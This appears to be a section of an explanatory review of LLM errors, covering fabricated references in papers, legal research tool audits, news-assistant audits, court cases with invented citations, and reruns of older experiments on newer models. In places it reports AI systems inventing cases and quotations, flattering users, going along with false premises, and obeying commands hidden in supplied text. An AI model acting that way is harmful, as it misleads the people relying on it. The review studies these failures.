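Volunteer and automated checks stop some of these papers before they appear on arXiv. arXiv gave Zhao and colleagues access to 30,981 manuscripts its moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2 per cent of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8 per cent of non-existent references passed moderation, because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects. However, arXiv does not ask its moderators to check every reference list.

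Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained after review and editing. Publication in a respected journal was only a limited safeguard. Among biomedical journals ranked by impact, the lowest tenth had clearly higher rates and the highest tenth clearly lower ones, but rates for the journals in between varied from 0.11 to 0.24 per cent with no consistent trend.

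Publishing an invented reference also makes later checks less reliable, because Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. The number of these entries that match no real publication has grown steeply since 2024. An author who checks an invented title there may find such an entry and conclude that the paper exists.

### Audits of legal research tools

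Companies that sell legal research tools have promoted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a solution to invented cases. In RAG, software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw product.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that claim. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance and put the questions to three commercial tools and GPT-4. They graded every answer themselves. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused, did not address the question or gave no citation for a factual claim.

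The three tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of the questions, and GPT-4 did so more often. This supports the companies' claim that RAG reduces hallucinations, but not the claim that it nearly eliminates them. The table includes approximate figures derived from the published ones.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
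| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 42% |

More than two in five of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were wrong, about the same share as for Westlaw's tool. Its error rate across all questions was only 17 per cent, similar to that of Lexis+ AI, because it gave so few complete answers. A lawyer who received an answer with citations therefore had much more reason to doubt it than the 17 per cent figure suggests.

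Magesh and colleagues describe invented sources and other kinds of error. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had overturned that test in 2022. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's false premise about Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's position on same-sex marriage and added more false details. Under the definitions used here, the last two are also cases of misread context, because one tool relied on outdated law and the other took a user's belief as fact.

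Legal questions are difficult for RAG because a relevant document may not apply. Two judgments may use almost the same words, but one may come from another state, or a later court may have overruled it. A search based on similar wording can't detect either problem. The correct answer may also depend on several judgments read together, or there may be no settled answer.

These products have almost certainly changed since the tests, but the results still circulate. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gave the range of 17 to 33 per cent in the present tense. An audit can show how a product performed on a set of questions at a given time, but it needs repeating once the company replaces the model or the search system.

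### News and election answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a much larger audit, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised the study with the BBC, and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries ran the tests. Professional journalists graded more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news.

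The EBU (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers. It found serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent and major problems with accuracy in 20 per cent. The overall figure is not a hallucination rate. The accuracy figure is closer to one, but it includes outdated information as well as made-up details.

One product also raised the average considerably. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of its sources. EBU and BBC put its rate of significant sourcing problems at 72 per cent, while every other assistant was below 25 per cent. If each product gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 per cent for issues of any kind:

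(4 × 45 − 76) / 3 = 34.7.

The same calculation for sources alone gives 17 per cent. Users of those three assistants would therefore have had a better experience than the headline suggests, but still not a good one.

Broadcasters have an interest in the result, because AI assistants compete with them for readers and sometimes attribute false claims to them. They are also well placed to recognise when an assistant misrepresents their reporting. The results showed some improvement over an earlier BBC test. All the assistants have changed since the study, so it is better evidence about the kinds of errors to look for than about how often current products make them.

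Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also reported that 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but this standard is much broader and leaves more to the grader's judgement.

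CyberScoop reports that when researchers repeated an earlier test in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, the error rates of two models had fallen to zero. But ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in primaries for governor 88.9 per cent of the time. Every name on such a list may be correct, so a test that counts only false statements would record no errors, but a voter might conclude that a missing candidate was not running.

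Mistakes about voting rules are likely because, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out, registration deadlines, postal voting and polling places differ between states and often between counties, and they change with each election. A model may therefore take the wrong deadline from a genuine official page about another place or year. A link to the right official website would let voters check, but fewer than 40 per cent of the answers in the tests that CyberScoop describes included one.

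### From Mata v. Avianca to 2,334 cases

The best-known court case was a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers defended them and supplied purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

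In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named as an author of the invented decisions. He penalised them both for the original mistake and for failing to admit it promptly.

This account comes from Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the most widely cited record of such incidents. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began it in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out cases in which only the other side made the accusation, as well as false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

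On 17 May 2026 the database contained 1,455 cases. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Over the same year, however, the number of cases per quarter fell:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth (to late November) | 117 |

Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools were the main reason for the decline. That is plausible because new models invent fewer citations, but the latest figures may still rise. The database grew by 879 cases between May and November. If courts issued these decisions at an even pace during the second quarter, only about 700 of those cases date from after 17 May. The other 180 or so would be older cases that Charlotin found late, and he will probably find some recent cases late too. Courts also take time to respond to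 a filing, so a fall in decisions reflects what lawyers did some months earlier.

Other counts are hard to compare with this one. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed UK cases. The legal writer Bryan Garner found 475 decisions by searching the legal database Westlaw in late July 2026 for "artificial" in the same paragraph as forms of "hallucinate". That search misses decisions in which the judge wrote "fake" or "fictitious" instead, and includes decisions that mention hallucination only in passing. In May 2026, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reported more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and a rising annual total. The rising total fits Charlotin's figures if the decline they show began only this year.

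Besides lawyers, Charlotin lists people who represented themselves, including one in Maine who cited two invented cases and whose complaint the court dismissed in June 2023. Case counts do not show which group is more careful, because calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings each group made and how many of those involved AI.

### How common false citations are in court

None of these lists gives the total number of documents from which its cases were drawn. Courts receive millions of filings, so the 2,334 cases could mean that such errors are very rare, or that most of them have not been caught. Charlotin takes the first view and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

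The best attempt to measure the overall rate of invalid case citations is a study by Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park, which covers millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. It unexpectedly found no spike after the arrival of generative AI. About 6 per cent of citations were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT, according to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026).

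Invented cases can appear in court filings without noticeably changing the overall rate of defective citations. For example, if a year's filings contained 10 million citations, of which 600,000 were defective for ordinary reasons, 5,000 more invented by AI would raise the defect rate from 6 to about 6.05 per cent. Small variations from year to year would easily hide that change. Zhao and colleagues could use a similar comparison in science because the share of unmatched references was much smaller to begin with.

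Sobel, Liu and Park also question what makes a citation "fake", distinguishing whether it leads to an existing authority from whether it describes that authority defensibly. A citation with the wrong page number may still lead a reader to the right case, and one that is correct in every detail may be attached to a claim that the judge never made. According to Legal Theory Blog, they see no difference in form between hallucinations and human errors, and argue that courts should treat a defective citation the same way whether a person or a model produced it.

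Their position has a practical advantage, because a judge usually can't tell whether a misquotation came from a model or from a lawyer's own mistake. Six invented judgments do suggest a model, since few people would make up whole cases by accident. The origin also matters for preventing the next error. Proofreading can catch a mistyped page number, but a lawyer who pastes in a model's research needs to look up every case.

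### A false report outside court

Consultancies have made similar mistakes. In June 2026, Craig Hale of TechRadar described numerous hallucinations in a KPMG report about AI. In the same article, GPTZero warned that citation hallucinations were rising. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-generated text, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

People probably find errors of this kind less often outside court. Avianca's lawyers had a strong reason to look up the cases cited against their client, and a judge could demand copies. A consultancy's report usually has no opponent, and a reader who wants to use its conclusions has little reason to check the footnotes. Nobody keeps a list of reports with such errors as complete as Charlotin's list of court decisions, so the few known examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

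### Why people miss the errors

In the Avianca case, the lawyers checked ChatGPT's citations by asking ChatGPT for the judgments. It could generate the text of an invented judgment just as it had generated the citation, so the copies added no independent evidence. A search of court records or a legal database would have returned nothing and exposed the error.

Checking a few citations is not enough when false ones are rare. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, an editor who looks up five at random has a 10 per cent chance of checking it. Looking up 25 raises the chance only to 50 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers have few false references, so the ones an editor checks will usually be genuine and may give false reassurance.

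A person may also correct only part of an error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January 2026 the defendants pointed out invented quotations and false statements of law in a brief. The next day, the other side's lawyer admitted to revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, which a check for fake quotations alone would have missed.

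Finding those descriptions requires reading the cases, which uses up much of the time the tool saved. It also requires knowing enough to recognise a mistake, and the people who would benefit most from an LLM's knowledge are often the least able to do so. Early-career researchers are more likely to leave in false references, and in Bean and colleagues' trial of medical advice, a participant with a gallstone scenario accepted a model's suggestion of indigestion.

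Rules and penalties have not yet solved the problem. Magesh and colleagues note that by May 2024 more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, but Liu and colleagues found more fabricated citations in each later year. Garner points out that no bar association surveys how carefully lawyers now check citations, and that firms have little reason to publicise a change in their habits. It is therefore unclear whether lawyers ignore the warnings or check more carefully but use AI so much more that errors still get through.

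Software can do some of the work of checking citations. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 excerpts of legal briefs into which they had inserted errors like those in real filings. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5 found 82.8 per cent of the errors when it could search legal databases and the web. Without those searches, its detection rate was nearly 20 percentage points lower.

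| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 found with search |
|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% |
| Case name does not match the citation | 97.1% |
| Case content misrepresented | 84.0% |
| Words misquoted | 82.6% |

GPT-5 also found more than ten typing errors that human authors had missed in briefs written before LLMs. These figures measure only how many errors it caught. A court would also need to know how often it flagged correct citations. If about 6 per cent of ordinary citations are defective, even a perfect checker would flag many harmless slips along with the invented cases, and someone would have to separate the two.

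The pattern in the table suggests dividing the checking between programs and people. A program can check that every cited case or paper exists before a court or journal accepts a document, leaving people more time to read the sources behind the important claims. This works for citations because a program can look up their titles and numbers in a database. Sentences in a patient's record can't be looked up this way. A claim that looks invented may be based on a note from several years earlier, and a doctor can only find out by reading the chart.

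## Repeating old experiments on new models

Many of the best-known experiments on LLM errors used models that developers have since replaced. Repeating the experiments on newer models can show which results still hold. Queen and Zou, both at Stanford University, did this for 50 findings and published the results on 2 November 2026. Nearly half of the findings had largely disappeared, although that does not always mean the weakness behind them has gone.

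### How a finding expires

The 50 findings come from widely cited papers. Queen and Zou ran each paper's setup on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models were a mix of large and small, open and closed.

To compare experiments that measured different things, they converted each result to a relative effect size, e. A value of 1 means that the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means that it has gone. For a simple rate of errors, this amounts to

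e = rate in the newer model / rate in the original paper.

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They searched for every work it cited and found that 55 per cent of the citations were fake. A newer model that fabricated 33 per cent would have a relative effect size of 33/55 = 0.6, and one that fabricated 1 per cent would have 0.02.

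Queen and Zou then fitted a trend line to each finding, with the models arranged by release date. A finding counts as expired if the line has fallen to 0.2 or below by 30 September 2026. Suppose a paper came out in January 2024, and the line starts at 0.8 for models released in July 2024, then falls by 0.3 a year. The line reaches 0.2 in July 2026, so the finding lasted 30 months from publication.

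The threshold is fairly generous. For fake citations, it corresponds to 11 per cent, or five or six false entries in a list of 50. The newest models do much better. Given the 2023 prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, though some other models still fabricate them.

Of the 50 findings, 22 (44 per cent) had expired, 17 (34 per cent) had weakened, eight (16 per cent) had persisted and three (6 per cent) had strengthened.

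The expired findings lasted about 16 months on average, according to *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский's Russian news report on the study. A habit of reasoning at length about simple arithmetic vanished after a month and a half, while a stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The average can mislead because it excludes the 28 findings that have not expired. Two years after publication, about 60 per cent of the findings were still visible in new models. The expired share will probably grow, because the newest papers in the sample date from late 2025 and their findings have had only about a year to fade.

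### What faded under each of the four failures

Queen and Zou group the findings by research area, but many of them also fit the four failures.

| Failure | Expired | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Fake citations | Invented software packages; false statements in niche fields | – |
| Embedded training bias | More non-answers in Arabic than in English | Several social biases | – |
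| Contextual misinterpretation | Missing facts in the middle of long texts; dropping a right answer when challenged | Losing track of instructions over several turns; obeying commands hidden in supplied text | Praise that follows the user's preference |
| Over-generalisation | Using base-10 rules in other bases | – | – |

The hallucination results fit the pattern in factual tests, where models do worst on obscure subjects. Without web search, GPT-5.2 still gave many faulty references on HalluHard's research questions. But Walters and Wilder's prompts were easier, and the newest models are better than GPT-5.2. A student who asks for a short literature review is now much less likely to get fake citations than in 2023. This conclusion covers only whether the cited works exist, not whether the model describes them correctly.

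The relative effect size works least well for bias, because a bias can reverse. In Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, and GLM-5.1 favoured Black-sounding names by 1.60. The relative effect size would be −1.60/2.12 = −0.75. That is below 0.2, so the original finding would count as expired, even though the new gap is three-quarters the size of the old one. Something similar happened with one of the 50 findings, that models prefer abstracts written by AI to those written by people. Queen and Zou classify that finding as expired, although the trend line for the preference crossed zero.

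In tests of misread context, models can now find a fact anywhere in a long text, but they still have trouble with instructions spread over several turns. In the rerun by Laban's team, the loss of accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, a relative effect size of 0.85.

Newer models are also better at keeping a correct answer when a user objects, and seldom abandon it, but their praise for a piece of work depends more than before on whether the user likes it. Training on users' ratings is a plausible cause of this flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model praised almost any idea, and the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate likes and dislikes.

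The result on over-generalisation is narrow. A sum in base 9 has a definite right answer, and reasoning models can work through it step by step. Keeping a summary within the limits of its source is a different skill, and some models from 2026 still overstate findings.

Another strengthened finding is that models asked for a random number choose some numbers far more often than others, and the newer models are worse. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, found the same with words. At temperature 1, 27 of 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four attempts when asked to pick any word, and 94 per cent of the trees the models named were oaks. The software draws each token at random, but the probabilities are so uneven that the draw has little effect on the answer.

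### What an expired finding leaves open

A trend line can hide a model that still has the problem. Suppose that four of the five newest models have a relative effect size of 0.05 for fake citations and the fifth has 0.70. Their average is 0.18, which is below the threshold, but 38.5 per cent of the fifth model's citations would be fake. Queen and Zou acknowledge that a finding can expire while remaining strong in individual models.

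Current products do differ this much. Parikh gave coding agents a task in which the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Over six replies, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash always went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code and Kimi K3 never did. An average of those results would not help someone choose a product.

Choosing findings by citation count probably makes the expired share higher than it would be for LLM research in general. A striking result often comes from a model that did unusually badly, so the next model is likely to do better even without much progress. Developers are also more likely to hear about famous failures and fix them. It was widely known in the industry that models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but less famous weaknesses may have received no such attention.

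A test can also become less effective because its wording has become familiar. Parikh asked 45 models to choose between two reasonable options, such as calling a cat Luna or Willow, and added "right?" to some of the questions. With the added word, early GPT models agreed 4 percentage points more often and later ones 28 points less often. For Claude models, the change was from 7 points more to 32 points less. When Parikh used "maybe?" instead, all 45 models agreed more often than they did with a neutral question, by an average of 19.6 points, so a researcher who tested only "right?" could wrongly conclude that models no longer try to please the user. Some of the agreement with "maybe?" may be reasonable, since the word also makes the claim weaker, but the experiment shows how much one word can affect the result. Parikh also warns that a fixed public test can end up in the training data, and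 a model may then pass it without being any better at the task.

A lower error rate does not necessarily mean that people encounter fewer errors. If the rate of fake citations fell from 55 to 1 per cent while people asked for a hundred times as many citations, the number of fake ones would nearly double. Zhao and colleagues found a sharp rise in non-existent references in papers up to 2025, by which time models were already much better than GPT-3.5. The newest models in Queen and Zou's study came out after that period, so the number may have fallen since.

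Rerunning old experiments can make newer models look worse than they are. Sarkar tested 11 current models with a tight limit on output length and then with a generous one. Eight failed only under the tight limit, because many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer. An experiment designed in 2023 with a short limit would record those as failures to do the task. Answer keys also go out of date, so a key from 2021 would mark a model wrong for naming the current British prime minister. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined this mismatch in five popular tests of factual accuracy.

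### Papers about last year's models

Queen and Zou put their results online within five weeks of the date they fitted the trends to. Most research takes much longer. In a blog post about the study, Stephen Turner gives the example of an April 2026 *PLOS One* paper that concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

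Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated LLMs and dated each by the newest model it tested. Of the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97 per cent appeared after the successor's release. Slow peer review is only part of the reason. Among journal articles whose newest model had been superseded by publication, 80.6 per cent tested models that were already superseded when the journal received the article. The delay therefore arises largely while researchers choose a model, run the experiment and write it up, or while other journals reject the paper.

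Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, hand-checked 40 publications from the year to July 2026. The newest model tested in each had a median age of 281 days when the results appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, though in three preprints posted on the same day in July, the newest model was at least 455 days old. Only three of the 40 publications clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. Iacono picked the publications to cover a wide range of subjects, so the figures do not show what is typical, but Gabashvili also found newer models in preprints, using a much larger sample.

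An experiment can still be valid when the model it tested is old. Iacono separates the age of the model from what he calls claim currency, which is how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the technology has changed. If the experiment was sound, "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will always be true, but "Large language models achieve 68%" may be false by the time anyone reads it. The second version drops the model's name and changes the past tense to the present, two changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as over-generalisation when LLMs made them in summaries. Researchers make the same mistake when they write about LLMs.

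Iacono suggests that rankings and claims about what AI can't do need checking after every major release, while findings about how people trust or use a system may hold for years. He has not tested this. Bean and colleagues' medical trial has findings of both kinds. Its results on GPT-4o's diagnoses are out of date, but people will probably continue to leave out symptoms when they describe an illness.

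### When nobody can run the old model

If a finding disappears on a new model, rerunning the experiment on the old model helps to check whether the cause is the model or some detail of the experiment. With closed models this is often impossible. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6 per cent relied on at least one version that its developer had marked for withdrawal by June 2026, and 34.3 per cent relied on at least one that had already been shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these developers had been shut down.

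Biomedical research has the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models in 5,242 papers. About 42 per cent involved a model that had retired by the time of publication or was due to retire within the next two years. Only 2.9 per cent involved a model that had already retired, so other researchers usually have time to repeat the work, but not much. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 months after its release, and a third of the 172 papers that used it were published after the withdrawal.

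A service can also change while keeping its name. Fortune (2023) reported that, in an experiment, GPT-4 correctly identified 17077 as a prime number 97.6 per cent of the time in March 2023 and 2.4 per cent of the time in June. GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. Since the right answer was always "yes", the models may only have changed how often they said "yes", without getting better or worse at arithmetic. Either way, a result for "GPT-4" in March did not describe the service people used in June. Developers now offer dated versions that should stay the same, but Dong and colleagues found that only 14 per cent of mentions of closed models specified one.

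Old versions of conventional software are usually easier to run again than old language models. A statistician who doubts a result from 2015 can install the 2015 version of the program, run the original code on the original data and compare the output with the current version's. If the outputs differ, the changelog may explain why. Software that runs only on a company's servers lacks this advantage, so the difference depends partly on whether users have their own copy.

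Open models are closer to the statistician's program, because anyone can keep the weights. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend archiving them with the paper when a result must stay repeatable for a long time. But researchers mostly use small open models. In Dong and colleagues' sample, models with 7 or 8 billion weights made up 44 per cent of the mentions of open models of known size, and results from these may not apply to the much larger systems behind popular chatbots. Researchers who need a closed model can at least save its raw output, as Sarkar did. Others can then check the analysis after the model is withdrawn, though they can't ask it new questions.
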